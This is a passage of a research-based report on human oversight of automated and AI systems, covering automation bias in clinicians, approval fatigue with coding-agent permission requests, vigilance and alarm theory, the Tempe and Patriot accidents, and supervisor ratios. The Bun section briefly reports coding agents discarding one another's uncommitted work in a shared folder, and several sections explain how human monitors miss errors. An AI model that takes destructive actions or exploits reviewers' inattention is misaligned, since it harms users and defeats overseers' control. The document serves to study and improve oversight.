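*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unchanged recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six cases. Average diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% for physicians with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% for those with flawed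 ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not whether training helps, because both groups had taken the course.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, then saw a language model's answer with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

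In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the model. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so confusing questions may have produced both plausible citations and hesitant physicians. Even so, the result is worrying for designers who add sources to help people check an AI, because the sources were most persuasive when checking should have led the physician to reject the answer.

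Experience seems to help, but studies disagree about how much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation chose correctly in about 90% of cases either way. The cases were fictional and included no images, so the study tests how residents weighed a reported risk, not how well they read scans.

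An earlier experiment with mammograms found that wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The initial run of correct suggestions may partly explain why experience protected these readers less than it did the residents.

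A trial in pathology was more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists made a diagnosis worse by adopting the wrong prediction in 12 of them. Those 12 are only 0.2% of all observations, mainly because the model was rarely wrong, but they are 10% of the model's errors. This is still a good result, although pathologists may have got some of the other 108 cases wrong independently of the AI.

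In the experiments with deliberate errors, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that included advice, excluding Dratsch's trust-building cases. A doctor who sees that many errors has a good chance of noticing that the system is unreliable. The same doctor might miss a larger share of the errors on a ward where one recommendation in fifty is wrong.

### When a human and an AI do better together

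An approval step can also fail because people reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

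*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial, by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, the physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

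When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was correct 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. When sorting pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and people with AI 90%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

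If that's right, human approval helps most where the AI is weaker than its reviewer, and it may lower accuracy where the AI is stronger. A hospital might still want a reviewer for a strong AI if it would accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for preventing a few fatal doses. The experiments measured overall performance, such as accuracy, so the hospital would also need evidence that reviewers catch those particular errors.

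Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers analysed included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together fell 0.31 short of the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the combination was 0.30 ahead, although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

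None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the reply's explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also be hard to apply in some parts of medicine, where a radiologist who approves an AI's reading may not learn the true diagnosis for months, if ever.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may become less useful if working with AI makes them worse at the task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

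The fall is large enough to matter to patients, and it fits the idea that doctors who get used to the AI search less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also covered only a few months and did not test the doctors' skill directly, so it can't show whether they had lost an ability or just a habit of attention, or whether either would return with practice.

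RAPS warns manufacturers and hospitals that automation can reduce users' skills, or can require more training than the same work done by hand. People who approve an AI's actions may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors a few years after the product is introduced than was measured at its introduction.

### How people approve a coding agent's commands

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than a medical device does, sometimes hundreds of times a day. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of its permission requests and described "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

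If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to measure how many dangerous commands people approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

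Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who rejected only 13.6% of the errors in the 10,000 proposals above would let through 173 of the 200, instead of 80.

Real users might do better than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing permission requests with its automatic guard, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But fatigue would explain the fall during a session, and it probably affects real users too. Many real users had already changed their settings so that they no longer had to approve each action.

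This is strong evidence against relying on frequent, routine approvals to stop dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence against having a person carefully review one important change. Anthropic acknowledges that the guard is arguably a step backwards for people who already check every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

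### Ways to improve the approval step

One proposal is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated a version in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The simulation combined recorded judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In all ten, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

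However, the gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and the method was worse at stopping wrong ones. When a person and a wrong AI disagreed, the second person sided against the AI in only 47% of cases, while people who received the AI's advice directly rejected it in 80%. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody checks the case again. The method therefore suits tasks where average accuracy matters most, and is a poor choice where approval is meant to block a rare, dangerous action. It also takes more time, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. At two minutes per judgement, review would take about 407 to 497 hours instead of 333.

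Asking people to commit to an answer first gives only limited protection. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model. The person's answer also has to stay hidden from the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a diagnosis typed in by a clinician can turn up in the model's output as if the model had reached it independently.

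Another way is to send people only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Suppose a confidence score picks out 2,000 of the 10,000 proposals, and these contain 140 of the 200 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors stops 84 in 67 hours, compared with 120 in 333 hours for a full review. The reviewer may also stay more alert, because 7% of the selected cases are wrong instead of 2%. But the other 60 errors, in the cases where the AI was most confident, go through without review.

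Some evidence suggests that a good warning helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating did not depend on ChatGPT's confidence, which may be why it worked when the confidence displays in Vaccaro's analysis generally did not. However, the trial tested both cues together, and half of its cases contained errors. If errors were rarer and most ratings were green, people might stop checking the green cases.

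Hospitals could also plant errors among real proposals, as Anthropic did, as long as approving one has no effect. This measures the catch rate directly. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. Anthropic used the method only to measure review, so its study doesn't show whether planting errors makes people more careful. It might, because reviewers could learn at once whether they were right. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro's analysis lacked this kind of feedback.

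The remaining option is for the agent to ask less often and about more important things. Anthropic's figures suggest this would help, since users rejected plans 13 times as often as single commands, and testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. And a person who approves a plan has not approved everything the agent might do to carry it out. A sensible compromise is for the agent to ask for approval of the plan, and again before any action that departs from it or can't be undone.

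## Supervisory control: the AI acts and a human watches

Under supervisory control, the AI keeps acting even if nobody is watching, so protection depends on somebody noticing a wrong action in time to stop it. Research on radar operators, process plants and cars suggests that people do this badly when wrong actions are rare.

### What a supervisor does

In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy define the human's work as including starting and adjusting an automatic process as well as monitoring it. Sheridan divides the work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

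Suppose an infusion system keeps a patient's blood pressure within a range by adjusting the flow of a drug. The nurse plans by choosing a target pressure and a maximum dose, and teaches the system by entering them. While the system runs, the nurse monitors the pressure and the flow, and intervenes if either looks wrong. After the shift, the nurse may learn that the maximum dose was too high and set a lower one for the next patient.

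The pump repeats its cycle every few seconds whether or not the nurse is looking, and nothing in the cycle prompts the nurse to assess it. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares this arrangement to working through a talented assistant, and notes that an operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs help.

A supervisor can intervene in a single action or change the goal behind all of them. Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, did the latter in May 2026 while using many copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's code from one programming language to another. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents began to interfere with one another about two minutes into the main run, because some issued commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work in a shared folder. Blocking one such command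 would have protected only one piece of work. Sumner had the standing instructions rewritten so that no agent would use those commands, and the run resumed.

A new goal affects only later actions, but a mistake in the goal affects more of them than a mistake in a single action would. For example, if an insulin system's glucose target is wrong, every later dose will be wrong, even though the pump appears to work perfectly.

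### Three conditions for intervening

The ICRC says an effective supervisor needs continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls. COCIR repeats these conditions for medical devices. Any one of the three can fail even when the other two are met.

A nurse standing beside the infusion pump may have a working stop button and several minutes to press it, but not know anything is wrong because a loose sensor keeps reporting the last good pressure. Or the nurse may see at once that a valve has stuck open and still be too late, even with a finger on the button, because the syringe empties in two seconds.

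Aurora's driverless trucks are a real example of supervision without a mechanism for taking control. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to a US senator, that the company's remote staff can give a truck information or advice but cannot steer, accelerate or brake it. A staff member who saw a truck heading for a stationary car could not brake it, however early they noticed. Aurora's reason for this design is that it also prevents an intruder from driving the truck remotely.

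The ICRC warns that supervision can fail even when all three conditions hold. Besides automation bias and poor awareness, it names the "moral buffer", in which operators shift moral responsibility onto the machine. A nurse who thinks the pump is responsible for a dose may be slower to overrule it than one who feels responsible for the dose.

Engineers can measure how much time a supervisor has to intervene, and test a stop button, before a device goes on sale. The supervisor's awareness is harder to ensure, because it depends on what they have been doing for the past hour, and they have little to do when the device works well.

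### Why good automation makes supervision harder

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper on process control, argues that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must watch for conditions that the designers did not foresee, and take over when they arise.

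The operator has also had little practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. When an emergency starts, an operator who has only been watching must work out where the process is heading, while someone who had controlled it for the past hour would already have a sense of this. Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if an infusion pump keeps raising the dose to hold a patient's blood pressure steady, the pressure would look normal until the pump reached its maximum dose. By then, the patient could be bleeding badly.

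Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training their operators. Manufacturers will probably find this unwelcome, since the usual business case for automation includes needing fewer skilled staff.

Part of the argument rests on wartime research into vigilance. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) studied why radar operators missed submarines late in their watch. Participants watched a blank clock face for two hours as its pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each later one. Most of the decline occurred early, so shortening a watch from two hours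 to one would not have prevented it.

The jumps were easy to see, and the participants had nothing else to do. A supervisor usually has other work, and on a ward there is a lot of it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do a flight simulation with two manual tasks, tracking and fuel management, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants detected about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they detected about 82%. When people had no other task, they detected nearly all the failures. People thus seem to shift their attention to their other tasks when a machine has a steady record of good performance.

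*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested whether people's degree of involvement affects how well they perform when an automated system fails. For driving navigation decisions, each participant either decided alone, received advice from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), approved its choices, could veto its choices, or left everything to it. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

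People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually, and intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. When asked about the situation, participants under automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris therefore attributed the delay more to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer than to any failure to look.

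The task was a short laboratory exercise, so the size of the delay is weak evidence of what would happen in an intensive care unit. The pattern is still a problem for proposals to fix supervision by checking where people are looking. An eye tracker could confirm that a nurse has read every number on the screen, but not that the nurse could say what the patient needs next.

### Alarms when faults are rare

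Designers often add an alarm so that the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. Like the supervisor, the alarm has to distinguish faults from normal variation. Either can report a real fault (a hit), fail to report one (a miss), report a fault that isn't there (a false alarm), or correctly report nothing.

Signal detection theory explains how often each result occurs by separating sensitivity, which is how well the watcher can tell a fault from normal running, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting. The usual measure of sensitivity is

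d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms without changing d′. Only a better sensor, display or watcher raises it.

The distinction also suggests two explanations for Mackworth's finding. Participants who missed more jumps may have become less able to see them, or may have learned that jumps were rare and started to demand more evidence before reporting one. Later studies found both effects. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard they hold in memory. If so, showing a pump's normal range beside its current reading should help a tired nurse more than a reminder to be careful.

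Even a sensitive alarm is usually wrong when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a pump 10,000 times, and 10 of the checks fall during a real fault. The alarm sounds for 90% of the faults and for 2% of the normal checks, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. There are then 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so about one alarm in 23 is real. In general,

share of alarms that are true = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

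where p is the share of checks with a fault, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. With the same alarm and different fault rates, the results are:

| Checks with a fault | True alarms per 10,000 checks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% |

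If a manufacturer makes its pump ten times more reliable, an alarm is therefore much less likely to signal a real fault, even though the alarm works as before.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. A nurse who responded at random to 4% of the alarms from the pump above would probably miss all 9 real ones. In practice, nurses do better when they can glance at the patient or another monitor before deciding, but this check takes time and needs someone within sight of the bed.

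There are about 22 false alarms for each true one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if ignoring a real fault does more than 22 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. Ignoring a fault clearly does that much harm when the drug can stop the heart, but 200 unnecessary trips across a ward also take a nurse away from other patients.

The designer could instead raise the criterion until only 0.1% of normal checks set off the alarm. With the same d′, the hit rate falls to about 60%. The alarm now sounds about 16 times in 10,000 checks, and 6 of those alarms are real. That is credible enough for people to run, but the alarm misses four faults instead of one. Changing the threshold always trades false alarms against missed faults. A second sensor that fails for different reasons would raise sensitivity, so adding one usually helps more than adjusting the threshold further.

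### The Tempe crash

Uber's engineers faced the same problem with a car that might brake for hazards that were not there. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

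| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The system detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 s | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
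| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer left |
| Impact | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour |

The operator had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So two of the ICRC's conditions were met, but the condition of awareness was not. The operator had about a second to react only because they looked up so late. The average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was 2.72 seconds.

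The software did little to restore the operator's awareness. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which held back any planned braking for one second to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Accounts differ on whether the software warned the operator. IEEE Spectrum reports that it gave an alert as the suppression began, while *Preliminary Report* (2018), an account of the NTSB's early findings by the radio station KJZZ, states that Uber had not designed it to warn of a possible collision. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most drivers.

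Uber had thus dealt with false alarms by relying on the human to respond to real ones, while giving the human almost no time to do so. It had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes an expert who estimated from the preliminary findings that braking over the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the speed from 43 to 24 miles an hour. The pedestrian might still have died, but the car would have had less than a third as much energy when it hit her.

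The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had failed to manage that risk. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but the company rarely reviewed the footage. At the time of the crash, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route, conditions close to those in which Mackworth's participants began to miss signals.

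The crash shows that Uber's safety case required continuous attention that nobody was checking. The difficulty of staying vigilant doesn't fully explain what happened, since an operator watching a television show has stopped trying to monitor. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's braking system available during automated driving. Of these measures, only the braking system would still work if both operators looked away.

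### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its software sorts radar tracks by fixed rules about speed, height and flight path, without machine learning. The system can either recommend an attack or carry one out unless the crew intervenes.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered many kinds of missile used around the world. The Tornado also did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire,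 and they launched a missile.

The crew had a minute in which they could have declined to fire, but they lacked a second source of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and paid little attention to recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

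The ICRC describes air defence accidents in which the system fires before an operator can deactivate it. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew made the decision to fire, so the arrangement was closer to direct control and doesn't fit that description. The loss of an American F/A-18 on 2 April fits it better. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a Patriot unit saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order an attack. The system was in automatic mode, and only keeping the launchers on standby had prevented it from firing. It fired at once and killed the pilot.

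That crew had a mechanism but misunderstood what their command would do. A supervisor needs to know the machine's mode as well as the state of the outside world. Designers can help by making the machine require confirmation before any change of state that would release a pending action.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks, and noted that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even very unlikely errors could be expected. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which never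 came, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) drew lessons for air defence from research for the US Army in 2004. In a later paper for the Center for a New American Security, John Hawley traced the accidents to two causes: the Army had automated functions without considering what work this left for the crew, and crews had come to trust the automated system uncritically. Bainbridge had described the first problem twenty years before.

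### How many systems one person can supervise

The Tempe operator had one car to watch. Supervision saves labour only when one person can look after several machines, and Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how many in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number "fan-out":

systems per supervisor = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a system can run before it needs a person again, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If a software agent needs 2 minutes of attention and can then run for 8 minutes, a supervisor can attend to four others in that time, for a total of five. To supervise 50 agents that each need 2 minutes of attention, each agent must be able to run unattended for 98 minutes, since 98/2 + 1 = 50.

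This is an upper limit that assumes the agents take turns. If they need help at random moments, some will ask while the supervisor is busy with another. If running times and attention times both vary randomly around these averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 10 minutes with 50 agents, even though the supervisor is idle 9% of the time. With 25 agents, the average wait is under 2 minutes. A 10-minute wait is harmless when an agent is translating code but often harmful when an infusion pump needs a nurse.

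The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to recall what each system was doing, which grows with the number of systems. Most importantly, it assumes somebody knows when a system needs attention. An agent that has gone wrong without asking for help is counted as working well unattended, so fan-out can be high simply because nobody is checking the agents.

Sumner's account of the Bun translation shows how far one engineer can stretch these limits. Sumner used about 50 workflows over 11 days, not necessarily at the same time. Each was a loop in which some copies of Claude wrote code and others reviewed it. At one stage, four groups of 16 agents worked in parallel. By the formula, supervising 64 agents for 2 minutes each would require each agent to run unattended for 126 minutes, but supervising four groups for 2 minutes each would require only 6. Sumner supervised the groups by reading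 their output and having Claude edit the loop when something went wrong, and mostly did not correct the code by hand.

No one could have read all the code, because the agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. In the busiest hour they recorded 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. Two other copies of Claude checked each change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong, and a test suite with about a million checks ran against the finished program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents translated all 535,496 lines in about two days, and that Claude then had to fix about 1,600 errors before the program would compile.

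Much of Sumner's work belonged to Sheridan's other functions. Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. Sumner also had plenty of time to catch mistakes, because they could not harm users until Bun released the new version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so had an interest in reporting success. Even if the account is accurate, it supports supervising many agents when errors are reversible and an independent test can find them. It offers little evidence about supervising 50 agents that can each send money or change a patient's prescription.

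Robotaxi companies appear to have reached similar ratios on public roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. The real ratio is lower because not every car is on the road at once. Waymo's figure of more than 400,000 rides a week is a better guide. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride.

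Most of these agents are not supervisors in the sense used here. Waymo states that the agents do not continuously monitor any car, but answer questions the car sends when it meets something ambiguous. In its letter to the senator, Waymo adds that the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. The car keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. An agent who sees the car only after it requests help cannot notice an error that the car has not detected.

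In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, some of whom work abroad, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. His office's resulting study, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate how long the cars run unattended, or tell whether a ratio of 43 cars per agent means that the cars are very capable or that the staff are overstretched.

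The companies handle simultaneous requests differently. Zoox said in its reply that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they are overloaded. This keeps the fan-out within what the staff can handle only if demand rises gradually. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at the same junctions at once, and the company later acknowledged that the backlog had delayed answers and added to congestion. Fifty machines running the same software in the same city can all need a person in the same minute, and neither the fan-out formula nor the queueing model allows for this.

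Markey's office, a critic of the industry, is very concerned about transmission delay. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, which matters much less for a car that has stopped to request guidance than the seconds a remote agent takes to understand the scene. The office makes a stronger point with an incident that the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

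Tesla gives its remote staff more power than the others do. According to Tesla's reply, they can take direct control of a car as a last resort, but only once it has slowed to 2 miles an hour or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. They connect only when the company's software assigns them a request for help. They can therefore move a car stuck across a junction, but they have no way to notice that a car travelling at 40 miles an hour has failed to detect a pedestrian, or to brake it in time.

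## No control: the AI acts before a human can intervene

Under no control, everything that protects people from a wrong action has to be in place before the system starts.

### Too fast, or nobody there

A function can be under no control for two reasons. The cycle may run faster than a person can follow, as when an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock. Or an organisation may have chosen to leave people out of the cycle even though they would have time to act.

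Breast screening offers a recent example of the second reason. Constantin (2026) writes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara has European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. If the software misses a cancer, a radiologist who looked at the image the next day could still correct the report in time, so the function is under no control only because no radiologist is going to look.

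Adding a supervisor to an implanted defibrillator would achieve nothing, whereas adding a radiologist to the screening programme would restore control but take up the radiologist's time, which can be scarce. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the United Kingdom's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. A hospital with such a backlog has to compare unsupervised software with a late human reading. It should still state whether the software is unsupervised because of staffing or because a human couldn't act in time, since only the staffing decision can be reconsidered.

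### What replaces the person

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety researcher John McDermid argues that when people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, they control it by deciding whether to let it run at all. That decision depends on the safeguards around the system.

The simplest safeguard limits where and when the system runs. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a Danish study of chest X-rays in which software could have correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' images, but only 6.2% in a group that included emergency patients. A hospital could therefore use the software for outpatients alone. Such a limit keeps the software away from patients for whom it is less useful or untested, but doesn't help when an outpatient has a rare disease that the software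 cannot recognise.

Engineers can also limit the system's outputs. The X-ray software may report an image as normal or pass it to a radiologist, but it can't prescribe a drug, so the worst it can do is give false reassurance. Limits do not prevent actions that are permitted but wrong. A pump with a maximum rate of 10 millilitres an hour can still give 8 to a patient who needs 2. A daily maximum would limit the total excess, but it would also cut off a patient who needed more.

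An automatic guard reacts to what is happening. McDermid's example of an "automated off switch" is a stock exchange that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The people who approve such a system can concentrate on the guard, which is often much simpler than the software it guards, but they need confidence that it will reliably detect undesirable behaviour and act fast enough to prevent harm. If a guard detects 95% of faults and acts in time on 90% of those, it stops 85.5% of all faults, and about one in seven still causes harm.

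A guard that shares a sensor with the AI can fail at the same time as the AI. If a blood pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the software keeps the drug flowing and the guard does not stop it, so the guard needs its own sensor. Human supervisors have the same weakness, and McDermid points out that a system whose supervisor has no independent source of knowledge needs about as much assurance as one with an automatic off switch.

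### When stopping is unsafe

An off switch protects people only if they are safe with the machine off. A self-driving car may have to keep driving for tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, and a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid calls the destination a "minimum risk state" and considers systems that must reach one the hardest to assure, because they must keep operating safely after something has failed, possibly the AI itself. For example, a car whose camera has failed must find the roadside without it.

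The same problem arises with a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug. If the software that sets the dose fails, stopping the pump could be as dangerous as letting the software carry on. In a reasonable fallback state, the pump would hold the last rate that kept the pressure steady and call a nurse. But if the patient then starts to bleed, that rate will be wrong and nothing will correct it.

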